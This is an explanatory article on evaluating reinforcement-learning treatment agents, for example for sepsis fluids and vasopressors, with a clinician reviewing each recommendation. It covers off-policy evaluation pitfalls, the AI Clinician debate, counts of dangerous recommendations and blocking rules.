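# Testing learned treatment agents on patients with a clinician checking every recommendation

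## What a learned treatment agent is and what a trial of one has to show

A learned treatment agent is software that recommends treatment using a rule it has learned from data, usually the records of earlier patients and sometimes a simulator. Hospitals have long used computerised protocols, but experts write the rules for those by hand. The agent recommends a specific treatment, such as a drug to give now or a dose of insulin before lunch, whereas a risk score gives a probability, such as that of death within a month, and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. The agent makes a new recommendation as the patient's condition changes, and each treatment affects the condition that the next recommendation must address.

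Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may appear only much later. Researchers have built them for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy, insulin dosing and other uses, but few have been tried on patients. When one is, a clinician can review each recommendation before it is carried out. Such a trial differs from a drug trial because the treatment a patient gets depends on which recommendations the clinician approves, while a drug has the same ingredients whoever prescribes it.

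### One patient in intensive care

Take a patient with sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Doctors hold up the blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment starves the organs of blood, while too much fluid collects in the tissues and can harm the organs days later. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, wrote this problem out in the terms of reinforcement learning, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. (Sepsis is also the condition that the AI Clinician, an agent published in 2018, addresses.)

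They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. The state is a summary of the patient in a given block, built from 47 recorded features such as vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The action is the combination of fluids and vasopressors that doctors give during the block. Each has five levels, either none or one of four dose bands, which makes 25 possible combinations. The reward is a number that scores the result. It is zero for every block except the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. For example, at eight in the morning the policy might return "second fluid level, no vasopressor". At noon, new measurements give a new state, and the policy might return a different action.

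Learning consists in a search for the policy with the highest value, which is the total reward that patients would collect on average if doctors followed it:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive blocks, E is the average over patients, and γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues calculated a value of about 30 for the physicians' actual decisions, using a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a γ of 0.95, an average stay of 13 blocks and a mortality of 21%. The arithmetic is 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21). On this scale, a policy that scored 35 would be better than the physicians' own.

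The state contains only what somebody recorded. A doctor at the bedside also sees the colour of the patient's skin and hears what the family reports, and the 47 features may include neither. The designers also choose which outcomes the reward counts. Here it counts survival but not, for instance, whether a surviving patient loses kidney function.

### Learning without experimenting

A reinforcement-learning program that plays a game learns by trial and error, and it can lose a million times without harming anyone. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) explain in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that an agent learning this way in medicine would have to try potentially harmful treatments to find the best one, a risk nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore rely on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns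 from a fixed set of past records and never acts during training.

Some experimentation on patients is still possible when an action is mild and quickly reversible, though not with vasopressors in septic shock. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) first collected data with a controller that picked the strength of stimulation at random, between a lower bound set for safety and the strength the patient's clinicians had already chosen.

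Past records can mislead an agent, because it can learn only about treatments that somebody gave. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis records, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with death in the records. The records included almost no equally sick patients who went untreated for comparison, and the algorithm rated the untried option higher. In a second exercise, the agent could choose only whether to put a patient on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because it had no other way to respond to a patient in trouble. The excess disappeared once the agent could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

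Any intensive-care doctor would spot the first of these errors, at least if it appeared that plainly. This is the case for having a clinician check each of the agent's recommendations before it is carried out.

### The clinician check and the joint policy

In a clinician check, a clinician reviews each recommendation for danger before it can affect the patient. A refusal is called a veto, but in practice clinicians do more than accept or refuse. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, lists accepting, modifying, delaying and ignoring, and points out that the result is a joint policy of human and machine. Because patients receive this joint policy, a trial with a check can measure its effects on them, but not the effects of the agent's own policy, which nobody carries out in full.

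One might hope that the joint policy is at any rate a compromise, with results somewhere between those of the agent and those of ordinary care. It need not be. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model it as a mixture:

effective policy = θ × agent's policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

where θ, the adherence level, runs from 0 (the clinician always keeps to habit) to 1 (the clinician always follows the agent). They give examples in which the mixture does strictly better than either policy alone and examples in which it does strictly worse, and they prove that even rare departures from the recommendations can make the outcome arbitrarily poor.

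When a clinician vetoes a recommendation and does something else, the agent's next recommendation starts from a condition that its own policy might never have produced. Mixing the agent's choices with the clinicians' can therefore give worse or better results than either would alone. Suppose there are two decisions in a row, each between treatments A and B. Giving A both times saves 90 patients in 100, giving B both times saves 80, and switching halfway saves 50. The agent always recommends A, and the clinicians on their own would always give B. If the clinicians follow the agent on a random half of the decisions, a quarter of the patients get A twice, a quarter get B twice and half get a switch. Then 67.5 in 100 survive, fewer than under either the agent or the clinicians alone. If switching saved 99 instead of 50, the same mix would save 92, more than either alone.

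The formula fits a real check only loosely, because a single θ treats vetoes as random, while a check is meant to veto the dangerous recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to let adherence vary with the patient's state and the action, which comes closer. But no model can settle whether clinicians veto the right recommendations. In a field experiment they cite, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced their firm's profitability by nearly 6%. That experiment was in retail, not medicine, but it is a reason not to assume that an override is an improvement.

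Trials often report the adoption rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out unchanged, as a sign of trust. The model shows why this can mislead. Adoption differs from θ because it includes cases where clinicians would have chosen the same action anyway. If that is true of 80% of cases, an adoption rate of 90% corresponds to a θ of only 0.5, because clinicians gave way in half of the cases where they would have chosen differently. An agent that merely copied current practice would have a high adoption rate but no effect.

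### Three questions that a trial may ask

People who talk about testing whether an agent "is safe and works" usually have several questions in mind, and a trial that answers one may not answer the others.

To assess whether the agent's advice is safe, the trial team has to count recommendations as the agent made them, before any clinician responded. Injuries to patients are the wrong measure because a recommendation that a clinician vetoed injures nobody. The team has to log every recommendation, including the refused ones, and judge each against a definition of a dangerous recommendation that they fixed in advance. The definition must cover failures to treat, as the sepsis example shows. The agent's own reward cannot replace this definition. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not enter an agent merely as large negative rewards, since an optimiser can offset a penalty with gains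 elsewhere.

A trial also has to show how well the check catches dangerous recommendations, which will be few if the agent is good. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous and clinicians stop 16 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A small bedside trial will therefore provide little evidence about the check unless the check is tested separately. Vetoes of sound recommendations matter too, because a clinician who vetoes everything catches every danger but makes the agent useless. The check can decay through automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, and alert fatigue, the inattention that sets in after too many prompts. Zhao names both as sources of harm that can occur even when the model itself is accurate.

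The question that matters most in the end is whether patients do better. Answering it requires comparing the joint policy with care without the agent, on outcomes patients would recognise, such as survival or complications. A good answer still leaves the other two questions open. For the agent above, 2% of recommendations are dangerous and the check stops four fifths of them, so 4 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000 reach a patient. A second agent that gives dangerous advice only 0.4% of the time, with nobody checking it, would let through the same number. The patients' outcomes could look identical. But if an exhausted clinician approves everything one night, five times as many of the first agent's dangerous recommendations will reach patients, while the second agent's rate will stay the same.

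DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for early clinical trials of AI decision support that Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts, covers clinical utility, safety and human factors separately, and also covers preparation for larger trials, according to the review *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, concludes that researchers should record from the start how clinicians review and override recommendations, rather than wait until they have established that the model is accurate.

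### The evidence ladder and the state of the field

Zhao orders the evidence as a ladder of six rungs. Each higher rung depends on those below it and does not replace them.

| Rung | What has to be settled | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether states, actions and reward match the clinical problem | Review by clinicians and others with a stake |
| Identification | Whether past records can support the comparison at all | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden causes |
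| Estimation | Whether the policy looks better than current practice | Several statistical estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Whether the result survives plausible changes | Subgroups, altered assumptions, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Whether the agent helps in real clinical work | Silent trials, randomisation, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Whether the benefit lasts after launch | Monitoring, renewed audits, rules for withdrawal |

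The first four rungs need no patients. The fifth is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, which runs the agent on live patient data without showing its output to the treating team. The ladder is one author's synthesis from a narrative review, and no regulator has adopted it as a standard. It is mainly useful for stopping people from mistaking one rung for another, especially a high score on old records for better care. But it has a gap for agents with a clinician check. It puts all three of the questions above on the fifth rung, so a team could move to the sixth without having learned whether its clinicians catch any of the agent's errors.

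Few studies of learned treatment agents have reached a prospective human trial. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their agent in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 had used only past records. The review is a supplement to a paper on another subject and should not be treated as a complete count. It also classifies each paper only by what that paper tested, so an agent that was trialed in a later paper can still appear among the 45. Even so, the counts could be off by a lot and studies using only past records would still far outnumber human trials. Well over half of the 50 studies used MIMIC, a family of public intensive-care databases from one hospital in Massachusetts, yet none of the three human trials took place in intensive care.

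The three differed widely in what they treated and in their human safeguards. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested an insulin-dosing agent on 16 inpatients, with physicians deciding whether to adopt its recommendations.

Gao and colleagues treated four people with Parkinson's disease by deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to the brain. Their agent set the strength of the pulses every two seconds, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. No human can approve a decision every two seconds, so clinical experts supervised the session as a whole. The team alternated the agent with ordinary constant stimulation in the same patients. They found that the agent used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy, while most measures of symptoms showed no statistically significant difference. They interpreted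 this as equal efficacy, but a trial of four patients could easily miss a real loss of benefit.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, gave 16 men with urinary incontinence after prostate surgery an app that adjusted their pelvic-floor exercises, fluid intake and toilet timing over three months. A typical action was to lengthen the exercises by 15 minutes. Clinicians reviewed a recommendation when the model's certainty was low or the patient's case was complicated, so a confident mistake in a simple case could pass without review. Leakage fell, but the study had no control group, and continence often improves anyway in the months after this operation. The researchers call their findings exploratory. Of the three designs, only the insulin trial's resembles having a clinician check every recommendation.

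## What past records can establish before a trial

For most learned treatment agents, past records are the only evidence available. They can expose a bad agent before it reaches a patient, and they show how often doctors have tried what it recommends. They cannot establish whether patients do better with the agent, because patients in the records received the treatment it recommends only when their doctors happened to choose it. The AI Clinician is a good example because its makers and critics both published detailed analyses, mostly from the same database.

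### Building the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent developed from the records of 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of one Boston hospital. It used the same four-hour blocks and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose as Gottesman and colleagues. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

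The makers grouped the patients' records, 48 variables per block, into 750 clusters of similar readings and treated each cluster as one state. They then counted how often patients in each state, given each combination of doses, moved to each of the other states in the next block. They removed any transition that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the agent to treatments that doctors had given with some regularity. The resulting table of frequencies is a crude simulation of an intensive-care unit. A standard algorithm found the dose combination in each state that led to the most survivors in that simulation.

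They built 500 versions of the agent from different clusterings and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. The agent's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on these admissions, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. It recommended less fluid than patients had received, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas patients had received them 17% of the time.

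The AI Clinician's makers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's, and rose as the doses diverged. This pattern is close to worthless as evidence that the agent is right, because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's makers, drew the same kind of curve for an agent of their own, a policy that picked doses at random, and a policy that never treated anybody. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

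### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a policy other than the one their doctors followed. The commonest method is importance weighting. It keeps the patients whose treatment resembles what the agent would have recommended, and counts each of them more or less heavily according to how unusual that treatment was:

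V̂ = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = the product, over all blocks t, of π_agent(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is patient n's total reward, and wₙ is that patient's weight. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, where aₜ is the action the patient actually received.

Suppose a patient stays for two blocks. Doctors give the agent's preferred treatment half the time in the first state and a quarter of the time in the second. A patient who received both has a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8, because only about one patient in eight gets that sequence and this one has to count for all eight. A patient whose doctors departed from the agent's choice even once has a weight of zero.

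The AI Clinician's developers used a variant that divides by the sum of the weights, which gives steadier estimates but adds some bias. For scoring, they also softened the agent's policy so that it chose its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. If a doctor departed from the preferred action once, the patient therefore kept a very small weight. If half of all doctors would have made the same choice, that departure multiplies the weight by about 0.0008.

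#### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Importance weighting assumes that patients in the same recorded state are comparable, whatever treatment they got. Suppose that half the patients in one state look grey and clammy, but this isn't recorded. Doctors give vasopressors to all of these patients, and 40% die. The other half look well and get none, and 10% die. Without vasopressors, 60% of the grey patients would have died. If doctors never gave vasopressors in this state, 35% of patients would die, compared with 25% under current practice. But importance weighting would estimate the mortality of this policy at 10%, because it uses only the untreated patients, who all looked well.

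If reasons for treatment missing from the records have biased an estimate, adding more patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong answer. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every reason for treatment, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that they do.

Designers can also lose information after it is recorded, when they compress it into states. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis agent on 100 clusters, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The repeats recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The patients, records and learning algorithm were the same each time, so most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary technical choice.

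#### Too few patients who match

Weights multiply from block to block, and long matching sequences are rare. Even if doctors agreed with an agent in 70% of blocks, a remarkably high rate, only about 1% of patients with a 13-block stay would match throughout. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set, only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

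Those 25 patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 blocks against 13 for the whole group. The evaluation of how to treat septic patients was therefore based on a few unrepresentative people. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients who match that policy are those too well to need treatment.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

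Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same oddity in the makers' own published results. In most of the 500 versions, giving no drugs scored higher than what the doctors had done. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the scoring.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), who built the AI Clinician, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received a drug. They denied that this bias favours the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. Their explanation of the no-drug score is surely correct, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's own score is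 reliable. An agent that often recommends drugs can still be scored on a small, atypical group of patients whose doctors happened to agree with it throughout treatment.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the agent from its published description, because its makers had not yet released their code. They used records from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into one-hour blocks. They then plotted the rebuilt agent's recommendations for one patient. Between about hour 20 and hour 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) was often below the usual target of 65 mm Hg, and the agent recommended no treatment.

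The makers objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no extra vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. These objections are fair. The plot does not show that the AI Clinician itself would neglect low blood pressure, but it did raise that question, and some of the makers later answered it by counting cases.

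Another disagreement was about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argued that an agent rewarded only for survival at 90 days cannot learn that vasopressors are meant to raise blood pressure. The agent's developers replied that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes led to worse survival in trials, so an agent rewarded for improving these measures might learn to do so at the patient's expense. The question is still unresolved in intensive-care medicine.

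As supporting evidence, the developers ran 2.5 million virtual patients through their table of frequencies under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% died, against 22.5% in reality. This is a good match, but it tests the table on treatments that doctors commonly give, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the agent departs from them. The developers also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so in the other 237, at most 5% of past decisions agreed with the agent.

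The two sides agreed on the main practical point, that the system needed prospective testing. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and they took it into hospitals only later.

### Testing the evaluation in simulators

The developers acknowledged that four-hour blocks were coarse. Jeter and colleagues had described how these blocks can mislead. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops sharply, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one block. The average pressure for the block is normal, so in the data the vasopressor appears to have been given to a patient with normal pressure.

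Frost and colleagues measured this kind of distortion in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. An increase in insulin prompted by a high glucose reading typically came 14 minutes after the reading, so the two usually fell into the same time block. The recommended way to prepare such records is to pair each block's treatment with the previous block's measurements, which prevents the agent from learning from readings taken after the treatment. But this also makes the high reading appear after the extra insulin it prompted, as if the insulin had caused it. More than 70% of the pairs were reversed in this way, and wider blocks reversed more of them.

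To find out whether this matters, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the FDA, the American drug regulator, accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. Eighteen of the virtual patients supplied training data, and the rest were used for tuning and testing. A simulated clinician, deliberately made less than optimal, adjusted insulin at irregular intervals, from ten minutes to two hours. The researchers turned its decisions into several sets of records, one with the original timing, one cut into ten-minute steps, and others grouped into two-hour and four-hour blocks.

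They trained three algorithms on each set. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them while staying fairly close to them. They then had each trained agent treat virtual patients at irregular intervals, as the simulated clinician had done.

With the original timing, both Q-learning agents clearly beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour blocks, all three agents did worse than the clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timing. With two-hour blocks, performance fell less, but no agent beat the clinician.

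Frost and colleagues also asked what a team with only the records would have concluded. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict an agent's total reward and needs no weights. For agents trained on two-hour and four-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. It was reasonably accurate for agents trained on the original timing. The evaluation went wrong because it used the same regrouped records as the training, so any action that regrouping made look good in training also looked good in the evaluation.

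Real sepsis care differs from this simulator in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. The simulator tracks only a few variables, and its decisions come at random times, whereas a doctor comes sooner when a patient deteriorates. Still, 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had regrouped their data by time. In the simulator, the error made the agents look better than they were, so a trial team that relied on that result would go ahead when it should have stopped.

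Better timing does not make off-policy evaluation reliable in general. In *EpiCare* (2024), Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built a benchmark of invented diseases, each with hidden stages and 16 possible treatments. For each disease, they trained agents on 131,072 simulated patients and used records from another 131,072 to estimate how well the agents would do. They made these estimates with five methods, four of them forms of importance weighting, and compared them with the results when the agents treated new simulated patients.

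The evaluation method most similar to the one used to score the AI Clinician had a typical error of 2.3 points for an agent that imitated the recorded decisions and 4.3 points for another that stayed close to them. For the other five agents, the error ranged from about 11 to 61 points, on a scale where the best agents earned close to 80. Neither of the two agents with small errors beat the simulated standard of care, so the method was reliable only for agents that there would be little reason to test.

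These were favourable conditions. The data came from a simulated randomised trial, so no doctor's unrecorded reasons could bias the comparison, and there were far more patients than in any real trial of this type. Hargrave and colleagues expect the methods to do worse on clinical data.

### Counting dangerous recommendations

An estimated value summarizes a whole policy in one number. The clinician check requires more specific information about how often the agent recommends something dangerous, and for which patients. Past records are much better for measuring this than for estimating a policy's value, because the count requires only the patient's condition and the agent's recommendation, not a guess about what would have happened next.

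Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out such a count for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included several of the system's original makers, worked with expert clinicians to define four scenarios covering too little and too much of each drug. They applied these to 984,269 decision points in the Boston database. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

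| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Vasopressor overdose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Fluid withheld | Mean arterial pressure 55 mm Hg or less, central venous pressure 5 mm Hg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
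| Fluid overload | Mean arterial pressure 75 mm Hg or more, central venous pressure 15 mm Hg or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 mL/hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 2.2% of decision points, and the AI Clinician recommended one at about 2.0%. The AI Clinician did better than the clinicians in three scenarios, but the difference in the withheld-fluid scenario was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each such decision in the training data, and its rate fell to 1.9%, or 18,929 recommendations.

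The overall percentages understate how often patients at risk face dangerous decisions. At most 16% of decision points met the condition for any scenario, and at the rest a dangerous decision of these kinds was impossible. A trial team should therefore report the rate among patients at risk, separately for each scenario.

The doctors' 2.2% may also include reasonable decisions, so it is not an error rate. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had stopped, but acknowledge that some dying patients remained, and doctors may reasonably leave low pressure untreated in those patients. Doctors may also raise the pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The untreated patients with low pressure tended to have less organ failure than others, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate it. These possibilities weaken the comparison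 between the agent and the doctors. They affect the agent's own count less, because the agent could not see these reasons and so could not have acted on them.

#### Why a penalty does not exclude a danger

As Zhao warned, gains elsewhere can offset a penalty. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The agent will still leave a patient with low blood pressure untreated if it estimates that doing so raises the chance of survival by more than that. The records could easily produce such an estimate, because the patients whom doctors left untreated were often healthier.

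Clustering can also dilute the penalty, because the original AI Clinician gives everyone in a cluster the same recommendation. If only a tenth of the patients in a cluster have a pressure below 55, the average penalty for not treating that cluster is 3 points instead of 30. A larger penalty would further reduce dangerous recommendations, but its effect would still depend on estimates that may be wrong.

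Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, since off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a value of 90, the original 99.5 and the clinicians 0. These values are hard to believe because, on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, they imply that hardly any septic patients would die under the original policy and about half would die under the clinicians. In the original study, 19% of patients died within 90 days. The counts of dangerous recommendations are solid evidence, but these values don't reliably support the claim about performance.

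### Blocking rules and the checker's list

A fixed blocking rule is a test, written by hand, that runs after the agent makes its recommendation and before the clinician sees it. If the patient's pressure is above 95 and the recommended vasopressor dose is above 0.65 µg/kg/min, the software withholds the recommendation. Unlike a penalty, the rule applies however large the estimated benefit is. It should use the latest measurement rather than a four-hour average, which might hide an important drop or peak.

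Withholding a recommendation is enough in the two overdose scenarios. It does not help in the two scenarios that involve too little treatment, because a patient with low blood pressure who gets no recommendation remains untreated. In those scenarios the rule has to trigger an action, such as an urgent call to the clinician. Festor and colleagues draw this distinction between constraints that inhibit an action and constraints that correct an unsafe condition, but they tested only penalties.

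Blocking rules catch only what their thresholds describe. They allow a patient with a pressure of 56 to go untreated, and they allow a patient with a pressure of 50 to get 21 mL of fluid an hour. Festor and colleagues note that medicine has no agreed cut-off for low pressure, so they repeated their count across a range of thresholds. They also list hazards they had not yet defined, such as giving a large volume of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. A clinician at the bedside may recognise these hazards when the software does not.

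The same scenarios can therefore start the checker's list, with such further hazards added. The list needs to be agreed in advance, because the clinicians in the records left patients with a pressure below 55 untreated more than half the time. A checker who followed ordinary habits might approve many recommendations that are dangerous by the trial's definition. The definition should also state which patients are exceptions, such as those receiving end-of-life care. The trial team has to log the recommendations that a rule blocks, because otherwise a worsening agent would look safe for as long as the rules kept blocking its dangerous recommendations.

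### What to have in hand before going on

Before moving beyond past records, a team should know how many earlier patients in each state received the recommended action. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations is low. If five patients received a treatment and none died, the true mortality could still be as high as 45%. Where the numbers are too small, the agent can withhold its recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues point out that an agent offering several acceptable treatments is easier to evaluate than one offering a single best choice, since more past patients will match. Giving the agent fewer treatment options to choose from also increases the number of matches. For whole courses of treatment, the team should report how many patients match and how they differ from the rest.

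No single estimator is reliable on its own. Gottesman and colleagues compared several on one sepsis agent. The unweighted ones returned values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One that combined weights with a model of outcomes rated the agent above the doctors, but one that used weights alone showed no such advantage. When estimators disagree like this, the records have not established whether the agent is better than the doctors. It also helps to score a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment alongside the agent. If either scores higher than the doctors, the method is unfit to support a trial of that agent.

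Researchers should then test the agent on more recent records from another hospital, ideally the one where the trial will take place. This can be hard, as the AI Clinician's second database shows. The makers excluded 331 of its 459 intensive-care units because of sparse records, and had to use deaths in hospital because the database lacked survival at 90 days. Jeter and colleagues noticed that receiving 1.2 litres less fluid than the agent advised was associated with nearly double the mortality in Boston but no change elsewhere. The makers attributed this partly to the small Boston test set, and noted that their graph averaged doses over a patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement. The Boston records ended in 2012, six years before publication. The makers also acknowledged that the agent had used some laboratory results earlier than doctors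 would have seen them. A test on old records should use each result only from the time it became available.

Finally, clinicians should read individual courses of treatment, with the patient's measurements, the treatment given and the agent's recommendation side by side. Jeter and colleagues were right to do this, though the makers were also right that one course proves little. Reading a random sample of courses would meet that objection. A second set could cover courses where the agent and the doctors disagreed most, or where one of the hazards arose. The readers should come from outside the development team and judge each decision without knowing whether the agent or a doctor made it. If they find a dangerous pattern, the team can turn it into another scenario and count how often it occurs across the whole database.

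## Choosing the decision to test: one binary action or a range of doses

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. A trial team can make its own task much easier by testing a binary action instead, such as whether to start a drug now. The trial then covers only a small part of the patient's treatment, so the team has to choose that part well.

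### What two options make easier

A clinician can check a binary recommendation quickly. If an agent recommends the third fluid level with the second vasopressor level, the clinician has to judge the fluid, the vasopressor and the combination, and a dangerous dose may look much like a safe one. If the agent recommends either starting one drug now or waiting, the clinician only has to judge whether doing so would endanger this patient. The team can write a short list of dangers for each of the two recommendations.

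A binary action also makes disagreement easier to define. With a range of doses, the team has to decide whether a clinician who gives 0.22 µg/kg/min has disagreed with a recommendation of 0.20, and the adoption rate depends on the answer. With a binary action, the clinician either starts the drug or doesn't. The team still needs a time limit, because a clinician who starts the drug an hour later may have accepted the recommendation slowly or refused it and then changed their mind.

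Testing one binary action also makes it easier to trace an outcome to its cause. If an agent adjusted fluids and vasopressors throughout each patient's stay, and more patients died than under ordinary care, the team would not know which adjustments were responsible. If the agent had controlled only the decision to start one drug, the team could focus on that decision.

Having fewer options also increases the number of matching past patients for off-policy evaluation, and the gain can be large. If doctors match the agent with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the share of courses that match at all T steps is pᵀ. Here is an illustration with invented percentages and ten-step courses:

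25 options, 25% agreement per step: 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095, or about 1 course in a million

2 options, 85% agreement per step: 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197, or about 1 course in 5

A database of 10,000 courses would probably contain no full match in the first case and about 2,000 in the second.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that agreement at each step is independent of agreement at the others. A doctor who prefers to start a drug late will disagree for several hours in a row with an agent that recommends starting early, and the two will agree hour after hour about a patient who is recovering. If 85% of patients matched at every step and the other 15% at none, agreement per step would still be 85%, but 85% of courses would match throughout. If every patient instead had one or two mismatches, no course would match throughout. A team should therefore count the courses that match throughout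 in its own records rather than rely on the formula.

A high rate of agreement also doesn't show that the records contain evidence about both options. Suppose doctors start a drug in 3% of patient-hours. An agent that never recommends it would agree with them 97% of the time, but the matching patients would provide no evidence about the effect of starting it. Zhao warns that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least. The team should report separately how many past patients matched a recommendation to start and how many matched a recommendation to wait.

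### Which decisions are suitable

A good candidate is the decision to add vasopressin in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and adjust the dose as needed. If the pressure remains too low, they may add vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows them. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide when to add vasopressin.

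The decision to test should be one where clinicians are unsure which option is better. If they all agree, past records will contain few patients who received the other option, and the clinicians doing the check will veto most recommendations to try it. For example, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin at norepinephrine doses above 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, but this range comes from experience, not trials, so practice varies. In the OVISS data, clinicians added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min in one Californian hospital group and 0.6 in a Pennsylvanian group.

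Both options should also fall within usual practice, so that no patient receives a treatment that no doctor would otherwise have given. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a trial that compares two thresholds for adding vasopressin, 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min. They chose both from the range already in use in American hospitals. The clinician check is still necessary because an option that is ordinary for most patients can be dangerous for one of them.

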